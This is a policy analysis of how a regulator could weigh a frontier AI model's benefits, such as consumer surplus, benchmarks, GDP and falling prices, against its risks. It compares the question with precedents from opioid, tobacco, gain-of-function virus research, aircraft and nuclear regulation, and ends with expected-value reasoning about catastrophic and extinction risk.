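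The survey question covered every AI tool at once, which is a problem for a regulator judging a single tool. Someone who would want $100 to give up all of them might want nothing to give up one, since they could switch to another. The survey offers some support for this. People who used several tools didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one, and there was no significant difference between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. By July 2026 the estimated surplus had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, but only because there were more users. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, although developers had kept releasing better models.

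Researchers could ask people how much they would have to be paid to go back to last year's model. But before approval, almost nobody would have used the new model long enough to answer.

### Benchmarks built from real jobs

Before a launch, researchers can run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, in 44 occupations chosen from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The best models of 2025 were approaching these experts in the quality of their finished work, and scores had been rising at a roughly steady rate.

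Of the four methods, this one comes closest to comparing a new model with an old one across many kinds of work, but nobody knows what a point on the scale is worth. Suppose a new model produces acceptable legal memos 75% of the time, up from 70% for the old one. The improvement may save a few minutes if a lawyer still has to check every memo. But if a later model reaches 99.9% and the lawyer can stop checking, the last few points may be worth more than all the earlier ones.

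Real jobs also involve more than a benchmark can include. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two models that lead its capabilities index.

### National accounts

If AI were making a whole economy more productive, the gain should eventually appear in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. So far, AI's effect on GDP comes mostly from spending on building it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, extra spending on data centres had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of it went on imports,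 which don't count towards GDP. The building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

These figures measure demand, so the data centres in Furman's simulation would have added the same 0.3% even if they had never been used. He believes AI has also begun to raise productivity, but he left that out of the estimate and calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". In July he had put AI's total contribution to productivity growth since 2019 at about half a percentage point, according to 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He explained that most firms had yet to use AI on a large scale, that some had become less productive while they worked out how, and that perhaps 10% had learned to use it well and were gaining a lot.

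Federal Reserve economists are more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effect on overall productivity small so far, and thought that the recent improvement in American productivity had mostly started before generative AI spread.

GDP also leaves out most of what people get from a free chatbot, so it can't replace the surveys. A regulator can't add the two together either, because almost half of the people in the March survey used AI for work, and some of what they valued is already counted in GDP. Even a perfect figure would cover all AI, and no statistician could separate out one model's contribution.

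### From the total to the margin

Suppose all general-purpose models together bring a country benefits of $100 billion a year, and a new model would raise that by 5%. Its marginal benefit is $5 billion a year. If the regulator takes six months to review it, the country forgoes

$100 billion × 0.05 × 0.5 years = $2.5 billion

If we didn't account for people's ability to keep using the older models, we would estimate the loss at $50 billion, which is 20 times too high.

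The $100 billion is easier to estimate than the 5%, and the surveys suggest it is the right order of magnitude for the United States. The 5% is harder because it has to combine gains from many different uses. For example, suppose $20 billion of the total comes from programming, and programmers move half of that work to the new model and get 40% more out of it, for a gain of $4 billion. The other $80 billion comes from everything else people do with AI, where everyone switches but gains only 1.25%, or $1 billion. The total gain is then $5 billion, or 5% of the $100 billion.

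The answer then depends mostly on the 40%, the sort of number that METR's trials are meant to estimate. The six-month delay would cost $0.5 billion if the true gain in programming were zero and $4.5 billion if it were 80%. A range this wide is realistic, because METR's second trial did not establish whether using AI at all saved experienced developers more than a third of their time or wasted some of it.

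The margin also depends on when a model is approved. If two companies apply with equally good models, the first approval adds $5 billion a year and the second adds almost nothing, apart from what users gain when the companies compete on price. A model that would have been a great advance in January may add little by June if a rival has caught up. Drugs have this problem too, but less often, because the standard treatment for a cancer doesn't usually change several times a year.

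### How falling prices affect early access

AI of a given quality gets cheaper very quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question.

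At that rate, a job that costs $1 million on the day a model comes out would cost about $280,000 six months later. Suppose the job is sorting a company's archive, which is worth $1.2 million to the company whenever it gets done. The company would gain $200,000 by doing the job at once and $920,000 by waiting six months. Early access is worth little to this company, but far more to a hospital that wants help with a patient who is ill today.

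Prices may be falling more slowly than this for the average buyer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted prices fell by about half in a year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models work through more text before they answer. Roodman followed the cheapest model at each level of performance, while Zhu looked at the whole market, so both can be right. If prices halved each year, the archive job would still cost about $700,000 after six months, and the company would gain less by waiting.

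However, prices fall largely because companies release new models, so a regulator that delayed every new model would delay the cheaper ones too. Tabarrok (2026) stresses in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that frontier models are getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance as well as smarter. If customers spend $10 billion a year on AI and a new model could do the same work at half the cost, a six-month delay would cost them $2.5 billion even if the model can do nothing new. But such a model should add little risk, so there would be less reason to review it for six months.

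### Benefits that arrive years later

Some of the largest hoped-for benefits are in medicine, and a regulator would have to decide whether to approve a model long before they arrived. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, and gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well. By then, most AI models on sale when the trial began will probably be obsolete.

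In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei expects AI's biggest humanitarian benefits to come from biomedicine. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in saying so. But he also notes that a candidate drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators, and he fears that AI will produce more candidates than they can handle. Even if a model finds good molecules faster, the speed of trials and reviews limits how soon patients benefit.

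If an older model would also have led to a drug, a new model should be credited only with the lives saved by finding the drug sooner. Suppose a laboratory would find a drug in six months with the new model and in nine months with the old one, and the drug will save 10,000 lives a year. If a regulator holds the new model back for six months, the laboratory carries on with the old one and finds the drug three months late. If the drug works and the later steps take just as long, 2,500 people die whom it would have saved. That is a terrible loss, but it is half the 5,000 deaths that a six-month delay suggests. Most candidate drugs also fail, so the expected loss is smaller still.

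If the old model could never have found the drug, the delay would hold the drug back by the full six months and lead to 5,000 deaths. So the regulator needs to know whether the new model can do something that older ones can't do at all, which is hard to tell from an average speed-up.

### When one person's gain is another's loss

Some of AI's measured benefits come at somebody else's expense. Suppose a company replaces a translator it pays $50,000 a year with a model that costs $5,000 a year to run. The company saves $45,000. If the translator finds another job at $35,000, she loses $15,000, and their combined gain is $30,000. If she spends the year out of work, she loses $50,000, and their combined loss is $5,000.

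A trial in the company's office would record a large saving in both cases. A survey of AI users wouldn't include the translator unless she also used a chatbot, and then it would record only what the chatbot was worth to her. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out such side effects, good and bad.

Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on employment so far as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They think most of the transition is still to come. Amodei sees a decent possibility of significant and lasting job losses.

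Drug regulators ignore losses like these. If a pill replaces an operation, the FDA doesn't subtract the surgeons' lost income from the pill's benefits. An AI regulator could do the same and leave displaced workers to the rest of government. Other parts of government can help them in ways a regulator can't, such as through the wage insurance Amodei suggests for people who have to take a lower-paid job. That is reasonable while the losses are small. But a regulator that counted the company's $45,000 as a benefit and ignored the translator's loss would overstate the model's value.

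### The case against an "FDA for AI"

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said the administration was considering whether to require developers to prove advanced models safe before release, as drug makers must. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in reply, argues that delay kills. Its main example is propranolol, the first widely used beta blocker, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it. The agency took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It calls the victims an "invisible graveyard" and, like the critics in the drug-lag dispute, blames overcautious officials.

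According to the essay, the same mistake would be worse with AI. A frontier model might help read scans, design drugs and find security holes, so delaying it could hold back the entire economy. Models also have a useful life of only 10 to 15 months, so a six-month review would use up about half of it, while a drug may stay in use for decades.

The essay is right that a regulator should count delayed benefits, but it treats the delay of one model almost as if it were the loss of AI. The FDA's delay of propranolol left American patients without any beta blocker, whereas people can still use the previous model while a regulator holds up a new one. Furman's estimate of half a percentage point since 2019 would make all AI so far worth about $170 billion a year to an economy of roughly $34 trillion. If a new model added 5% to that, a six-month delay would cost about $4 billion, or roughly 0.01%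 of GDP, which is a lot of money but not a halt to progress across the economy.

A model's short life also matters less than it seems. Its successor gives users the old model's abilities along with new ones, so they lose only six months of the improvement.

The loss grows if every review delays the next model. Suppose a developer would release a new model every year, each adding $5 billion to yearly benefits. If it starts work on the next model while the regulator reviews the last, users are always six months behind, at a cost of $2.5 billion a year. If it has to wait for approval before starting, a new model comes out only every 18 months. After six years it would have released four new models instead of six, and benefits would be $10 billion a year lower, with the gap still widening.

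Delay may also reduce harm. Testers might find a way around the model's safeguards that the developer can fix before launch, or banks and hospitals might have time to repair flaws that the model would help criminals exploit. In the original example, a six-month review is worth its cost if it prevents more than $2.5 billion of harm. The harm prevented is much easier to estimate for cyberattacks than for a small chance of catastrophe.

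But waiting doesn't by itself make a model safer. Six months in a queue at an understaffed agency would cost as much as six months of hard testing and prevent far less harm. Delay can even cause harm if the model is better at finding security flaws and the people who defend computers can't use it. The essay accepts that these defenders should get powerful models early, which would also reduce the cost of a review. If they and a few research laboratories would receive $3 billion of the new model's $5 billion yearly benefit, giving them immediate access would cut the cost of a six-month delay from $2.5 billion to $1 billion.

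The argument against delaying a model for review is therefore strongest when the model can do something urgent that no existing model can, and the review is slow and finds little. It is much weaker when the model does familiar work slightly better and testers have a real chance of finding a problem the developer can fix.

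## How have other regulators treated benefits when harm reaches outsiders or could be catastrophic?

A frontier model could harm people who never used it, and possibly a great many of them at once. Regulators of opioids, tobacco, virus research, aircraft and nuclear power have faced at least one of these problems. Some weigh the benefits against the harm to outsiders, while others limit the risk without considering the benefits.

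### Opioids

Opioid painkillers relieve severe pain, but they are addictive, and the pills often reach people other than the patient. US law requires the FDA to judge a drug based on the use described on its label. *Implementing a Public Health Perspective in FDA Drug Regulation* (Zettler, Riley and Kesselheim, 2018) examines how far the agency may also consider what patients and doctors do in practice.

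When the FDA approved Zohydro ER, a long-acting hydrocodone capsule, in 2013, it mostly weighed benefit and risk for patients who would use the drug as labelled. The capsule had nothing to stop people crushing it, and the agency's advisers had voted 11 to 2 against approval. They agreed that the drug met the FDA's standards for safety and efficacy, but they feared misuse. According to Brillient Corporation's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), the FDA replied that the benefits outweighed the risks for patients whose doctors prescribed the drug carefully.

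Four years later the agency gave outsiders much more weight. Endo had reformulated its painkiller Opana ER to make it harder to crush and snort, and people began injecting it instead. The pills were expensive and took a lot of liquid to dissolve, which encouraged users to share needles. Outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C followed. The FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks. Some of the eight pointed out that Opana ER was still an important option for patients who took it as prescribed. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to stop selling it, the first time the agency had acted to remove an opioid painkiller because of the public health consequences of abuse.

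A month later, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended making this kind of reasoning routine. Its report, *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), advised the FDA to list every important outcome for patients, households and society, quantify as many as possible, and look for a common unit such as years of healthy life. The committee also wanted the agency to consider how a new opioid would change the use of others. It gave the extreme example of a drug that causes 500 overdose deaths a year but prevents 5,000 by drawing people away from other opioids. Approving it would save a net 4,500 lives a year, but a trial of the drug's own users would show only the harm.

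Congress confirmed in 2018 that the FDA may consider misuse of controlled drugs. In its draft guidance *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019), the FDA said it would count risks to "both patients and nonpatients", including children and visitors in the patient's home, and would compare them with the risks of painkillers already on sale. It asked companies for evidence from poison centres, police records and online forums. In its *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance*, the campaign group Public Citizen called the draft "woefully inadequate" because it gave companies little detail about what evidence to provide. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

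Even with good data, harm to outsiders is hard to attribute to one product. In 2010 the FDA approved a version of OxyContin that was harder to crush. Ten years later its advisers voted 20 to 7 that the change had reduced snorting and injecting. But they also voted 26 to 2 that there was no convincing evidence it had reduced misuse of OxyContin overall, and 26 to 1 that there was none it had reduced the risk of overdose. They thought some users had probably switched to heroin, although a study by FDA researchers found no evidence of this. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if better safeguards on one model led criminals to switch to another.

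### Tobacco

No company could show that a cigarette is safe and effective. That is the standard for drugs, and it does not apply to tobacco, according to FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*. Under a 2009 law, the maker of a new tobacco product must instead show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must consider the whole population, both users and non-users, including how many current users would quit and how many other people would start, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025).

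With e-cigarettes, the benefit goes mainly to smokers who switch to something less toxic, and much of the harm falls on teenagers who would never have smoked. Suppose a fruit-flavoured e-cigarette persuades 100,000 smokers to switch, who each gain two years of healthy life, and addicts 150,000 teenagers, who each lose one. The population gains 200,000 years and loses 150,000, so the product seems worth having if the alternative is no e-cigarette at all. If the alternative is a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette that would have persuaded 60,000 of those smokers and attracted no teenagers, the fruit flavour adds only 80,000 years of benefit for the same 150,000 years of harm.

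By September 2020 the FDA had received applications for more than 6 million products, and Courthouse News reports that the agency turned down over a million the following year. The rejected products included sweet e-cigarette liquids from two small companies, such as "Suicide Bunny Mother's Milk and Cookies". The FDA found no strong evidence that these liquids helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. It didn't evaluate the companies' plans for keeping the liquids away from children, because no such restrictions had worked before.

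A federal appeals court ruled that the FDA had changed its requirements for flavored vapes after companies applied to sell them. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set aside that ruling. It found the FDA's denials consistent enough with the agency's earlier guidance on evidence and comparators, and told the lower court to reconsider whether ignoring the companies' marketing plans had made any difference. Justice Alito's opinion suggested that the agency had still been working out its position, while Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that it had kept to its duty all along (Howe 2025, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*).

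The Supreme Court decided whether the FDA had treated the companies fairly, and left the agency to weigh benefit against risk. The law is vague enough to give the FDA a lot of freedom. Lindblom (2020), in *What Is "Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health"?*, observed that the meaning of that phrase was still unsettled 11 years after Congress wrote it. The Court accepted that the agency could work out the standard as it decided applications. If an AI law used similar words, the first developers to apply would have to guess what evidence the regulator wanted.

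By January 2025 the FDA had authorised 34 e-cigarettes, all flavoured with tobacco or menthol. In May 2026 it authorised the first in other flavours, made by Glas. The device works only near the phone of an adult who has proved their age with an official ID, and an app occasionally checks that the same person is using it. The FDA described effective age checks as an additional way for a flavoured product to be authorised, alongside proof that its help to smokers outweighs its risks. It can withdraw authorisation if use among young people rises noticeably. In *FDA Puts Kids' Health At Risk By Authorizing Fruit Flavored E-Cigarettes*, the American Lung Association objected that the agency was putting "far too much faith" in unproven technology.

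The tobacco law also has a large gap. Cigarettes on sale in February 2007 never needed FDA permission, so the agency applies a strict test to e-cigarettes while cigarettes, which cause most tobacco deaths, remain on sale. An AI law that covered only new models would have the same flaw if older models had weaker safeguards.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The experiments might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, or let vaccine makers start work earlier. But the altered virus might also cause a pandemic if a worker caught it or somebody stole it.

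"Gain-of-function research" is a loose term for experiments that give a virus new or stronger abilities. This research is the closest precedent for frontier AI because its benefits are spread thinly and hard to predict, while an accident could kill people with no connection to the laboratory.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how officials should judge future proposals. To inform the board, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned a risk and benefit assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and a separate ethical analysis, according to the board's 2016 draft report.

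In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the board that Gryphon's eight-month study had three parts, each needing different data and methods. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents, partly quantified the risk of theft and misuse, and assessed the benefits separately.

For accidents, the calculation has three steps:

expected deaths a year = chance that the virus gets out × chance that it then spreads widely × deaths if it does

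The first step covers torn gloves, spills, faulty air filters and workers who don't report an infection. Engineers often analyse such chains of events with a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into a large one. The bibliography of Gryphon Scientific's *Risk & Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* lists the US nuclear regulator's handbook on the method. The second step depends on how contagious the virus is and how quickly health officials isolate the first cases. The third depends on how deadly the virus is, how many people are immune, and what vaccines and drugs exist.

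Gryphon mainly wanted to know how much a modified virus added to the risk of working with the natural one. Suppose a natural strain has a 1% chance of escaping each year and, if it escapes, a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. If a modified strain is ten times as likely to cause that pandemic after escaping, its expected toll is 100.

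The modified strain is ten times as risky whatever the chance of an escape. Gryphon needed a comparison that didn't depend on that chance, because it concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect someone.

However, a ratio isn't enough to weigh risk against benefit. The modification adds 90 expected deaths a year if the chance of escape is 1%, but 0.9 if the chance is 0.01%. Research expected to save 20 lives a year would be indefensible at a 1% chance of escape and worth doing at 0.01%.

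Estimates of the absolute risk differed by a factor of more than a million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did such work. Fouchier replied that his research would cause one less than once in 33 billion years. They differed mostly because they disagreed about how far accident records from other laboratories applied to Fouchier's.

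The comparison also depended on which strain was chosen as the baseline. Casagrande put the use of the 1918 pandemic flu strain as a comparator on the agenda for a February 2016 meeting. A bird flu virus that has gained the ability to spread between people is far more dangerous than its natural parent, but it may be no more dangerous than the 1918 strain, which some laboratories already study. A developer could similarly make its new AI model look safe by comparing it with the most dangerous model already available.

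Gryphon described most of the benefits in words and produced no single figure for lives saved to compare with the expected deaths. It looked at what each kind of experiment had contributed or might contribute, and whether safer research could do the same. Some benefits were concrete. Researchers had adapted coronaviruses to infect mice so that they could test drugs and vaccines, and had altered flu strains to grow faster for vaccine production. Whether the experiments would help spot dangerous strains in nature was more speculative, because that depended on officials collecting enough samples and acting on what they found.

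Because the risks were calculated and the benefits only described, readers could easily reach the conclusion they started with. A sceptic could say that only the deaths had been calculated, and a virologist could reply that the calculated risk was small and the knowledge invaluable. Few people could check the work in time. Klotz (2015) had less than a month to respond to a thousand pages, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* covers only the chapter on accidents.

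In May 2016, the NSABB concluded that most gain-of-function research needed no new oversight, but that the government should review the few experiments likely to produce a highly contagious and highly virulent virus before funding them. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a similar system in December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause.

Under that system, reviewers had to find that the potential benefits justified the potential risks, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and that the laboratory could do the work safely. The second condition is a real-life version of the strictest efficacy requirement for AI, which would make a developer show that a less dangerous model couldn't do the job.

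The reviewers soon let two projects go ahead, one in Kawaoka's laboratory and one in Fouchier's. The public found out from a report in *Science* in early 2019, and the government didn't publish the reviewers' reasoning. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that outsiders who might die in a pandemic couldn't see how the government had weighed their lives. Patients who take an approved drug, by contrast, get a label that describes its uses and risks.

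A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it in the United States at least until the new policy was ready. *Nature* reported in July that the NIH had suspended dozens of studies. Whether the suspension applied depended on what an experiment might do to a pathogen, so a scientist couldn't avoid it by showing that the work was unusually valuable.

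In 11 years, the government went from a pause to case-by-case balancing and back to a pause. The last change probably had more to do with the Covid-19 pandemic, and the suspicion that it began with a laboratory accident, than with new estimates of the risk. If nobody can calculate the balance of benefit and risk, the result depends heavily on who is in office and what has happened recently.

The government also controlled this research mainly through grants. A privately funded laboratory could do much of the same work without permission, although the 2025 order called for a plan to address this. Frontier AI developers rely on private money, so a regulator would need legal power over them from the start.

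### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new type of airliner before an airline can fly it in the United States. FAA rules require that any catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and that no single fault be able to cause one. In its guidance, the agency interprets "extremely improbable" as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

The figure comes from the accident record of the time. Airliners had a serious accident about once in every million hours of flight, and roughly a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, giving each a limit of one in a billion flight hours. If every failure occurred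 at that limit, a fleet that flew 5 million hours a year would still have a catastrophe every two years on average.

The manufacturer doesn't have to show that anyone needs the aircraft. Lower cost or higher speed can't justify approving a design with a two in a billion chance of catastrophic failure.

The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, showed how such a limit can fail. New software could push the nose down without pilot input. Boeing rated this fault in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to react correctly within seconds. The software therefore did not have to meet the one in a billion standard, and Boeing let it rely on a single sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

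After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In practice, the FAA accepted much more risk from an aircraft already in service than it would from a new design.

Aviation is a popular model for AI regulation, and Anthropic has made its own aviation-style proposal. But the FAA can set a numerical limit on risk because engineers can test parts until they break and airlines have logged many millions of flight hours. The risk calculation for the 737 MAX was wrong about human behaviour, which makes up most of the calculation for misuse of an AI model.

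### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety at American nuclear plants. In 1985 it adopted a rule for deciding when to order improvements at existing plants. The rule seemed to let the NRC consider cost in every case, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or enforces that standard, but may consider it when requiring additional safety. The court struck down the NRC's rule on ordering plant improvements because it blurred this distinction, then upheld a clearer version in 1989. Plants must now provide adequate protection whatever the cost. The NRC can order improvements beyond that level only if they add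 substantially to safety and are worth their cost.

The NRC applied both parts of this rule after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. It ordered every plant to keep equipment that could cool the reactor if all normal power failed, and treated this as part of adequate protection, so the cost didn't matter. Its staff also wanted filters on the emergency vents of 31 reactors with designs like Fukushima's, to catch radioactive material during an accident. They treated the filters as an improvement beyond adequate protection, so the cost had to be weighed. The benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost of roughly $15 million a reactor, but they recommended the filters anyway, for reasons they couldn't quantify. The commissioners put off a decision in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015.

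"Adequate" does not mean risk-free, and the law sets no numerical limit. In 1986 the NRC adopted a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death, but it did not make that goal the legal definition of "adequate". That leaves some room for judgement about what the basic level is.

The second step is also narrower than the FDA's weighing. The NRC compares the cost of an extra safety measure with the harm it would prevent. It doesn't weigh the value of the electricity against the risk of a meltdown. Its environmental reviews do consider the need for the power, but a plant must provide adequate protection however great that need is.

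Politicians have been pushing the agency to pay more attention to benefits. A 2024 law directed it to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy, and a May 2025 executive order directed it to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security. Neither removed the requirement of adequate protection. But since no fixed number defines "adequate protection", an agency under pressure could lower the level of protection without admitting that it had begun to trade safety for benefits.

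### Why some regulators balance and others set a ceiling

The FDA balances benefits against harms for opioids and tobacco. The FAA sets a risk ceiling. The NRC also sets one, then weighs costs when deciding whether to require further risk reduction. US policy on virus research has sometimes balanced benefits against risks and sometimes imposed outright suspensions.

| | Who bears the harm | Can the regulator stop it once it starts? | Can anyone estimate the probability? | Type of rule |
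|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | Patients, their households and people who buy diverted pills | It can stop sales, but addiction continues | Fairly well, once the drug is on sale | Balancing |
| Tobacco | Users, including teenagers who start | It can stop sales, but addiction continues | Partly, from surveys and studies of switching | Balancing |
| Virus research | Potentially anyone | Probably not, once a pandemic spreads | Estimates differ by a factor of more than a million | Balancing from 2017, suspension from May 2025 |
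| Aircraft | Mostly passengers and crew | Yes, by grounding the fleet | Well for parts, less well for pilots | Ceiling |
| Nuclear power | Workers and people who live nearby | Only partly; contamination can last for decades | Roughly, from models of rare accidents | Ceiling, then balancing |

In these examples, who bears the risk doesn't determine whether a regulator weighs benefit against risk or sets a ceiling on risk. The FDA weighs the two for opioids and tobacco, although both harm people who never got the benefit, while the FAA sets a ceiling for aircraft, whose victims are mostly people who chose to fly. But passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software, so their consent is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

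Whether the regulator can correct a mistake explains more. Opana ER caused harm over several years, and the FDA could track that harm in health records and then get the drug off the market. A regulator that can monitor the results and reverse its decision can approve a product on a rough balance of benefit and risk. The Glas approval relied on the same idea. A meltdown or a pandemic can't be reversed this way, which is a reason to require a minimum level of safety beforehand. But the FAA can ground an aircraft within hours and still sets such a minimum, so irreversible harm can't be the whole explanation.

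A numerical ceiling also works only if somebody can estimate the probability of harm. The FAA has such estimates for most aircraft parts, and the NRC has rougher ones for reactors. For virus research, a ceiling of one pandemic in a million years would not have determined whether the work could proceed, because Fouchier's estimate was far below it and Lipsitch and Inglesby's was far above. The government has instead suspended the work or asked a committee for its judgement.

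Another difference that may matter just as much is whether a regulator can reduce the danger without reducing the benefit. Boeing can add a second sensor and the aircraft will still carry passengers, and a reactor with a better cooling system produces the same electricity. The FAA and the NRC can therefore demand more safety and lose little except money, and airlines and power companies decide whether the product is still worth buying. But an opioid's pain relief comes from the same chemistry as its potential for addiction, and a flavour that attracts smokers may also attract their children. In Fouchier's experiment, the dangerous property was the one he wanted to study. A regulator that limits the danger in these cases also gives up some of the benefit, so it has to consider what the benefit is worth.

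Some safeguards for frontier AI, such as better security against theft or a filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents, take little away from ordinary users. A regulator could require them without knowing how much benefit the model provides. A model's skill at virology is more like Fouchier's virus, because limiting it would also prevent the development of some vaccines. The regulator would have to weigh that loss against the probability of harm, and experts may disagree about that probability as widely as the virologists did.

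## How should a small chance of catastrophe be weighed against ordinary benefits?

Suppose a frontier model would bring benefits worth $100 billion, but might also help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. The standard way to compare the two is by expected value. The regulator puts deaths and benefits into the same unit, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results.

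Governments weigh risks of death against ordinary benefits using the value of a statistical life, the amount of money they assign to preventing one expected death. Economists infer it from how people treat small risks, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use figures close to that.

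At $13 million a life, a million deaths cost $13 trillion. The model breaks even when the chance of the pandemic is

$100 billion ÷ $13 trillion = 0.0077, or about 0.8%

| Chance that the model leads to the pandemic | Expected deaths | Expected loss | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $130 billion | −$30 billion |
| 1 in 130 | 7,700 | $100 billion | About zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $13 billion | +$87 billion |
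| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $0.13 billion | +$99.9 billion |

An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and one who puts it at 1 in 100,000 would give the regulator opposite advice, even if they agreed about everything else. Their estimates differ by a factor of only 1,000, whereas the virologists and their critics gave estimates for bird flu that differed by a factor of more than a million.

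The $100 billion figure is also too high for a decision about one new model. In the earlier example, it was the yearly benefit of all general-purpose models together, and a new one added only $5 billion. At that benefit, the break-even chance of catastrophe falls to about 1 in 2,600. The probability should likewise count only the risk that the new model adds.

Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't settle the matter, because the highest estimate dominates the average. Suppose the regulator gives 95% weight to the expert who estimates the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and 5% to the one who estimates it at 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 2,000, nearly all of it from the higher estimate, so the regulator should refuse a model worth $5 billion.

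The regulator must also decide whose deaths count. If the million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 41,000 would be American. A US agency that counted only those would put the break-even chance for the $100 billion model at 19%, and would approve models whose risks far outweigh their benefits for people in other countries.

### When everyone could die

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied similar arithmetic to human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined a planner who can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use makes everyone richer but carries some chance of killing everybody. The planner should carry on as long as

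δ × v < g

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption, δ is the chance of extinction in that year, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones put a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. He set g at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate. If the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% growth, so the AI is worth running. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and the planner should never switch it on. Jones called both risk figures "completely made up".

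As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and need extra money less, so v rises. In the 1% case, the planner stops when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives.

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, v rises so slowly that the planner runs the AI for 40 years. In that time consumption grows 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

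With more curvature, the planner is far more careful. Jones's next case amounts to setting a person's well-being at 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Well-being is 6 today, rises to 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never exceeds 7. The planner now stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

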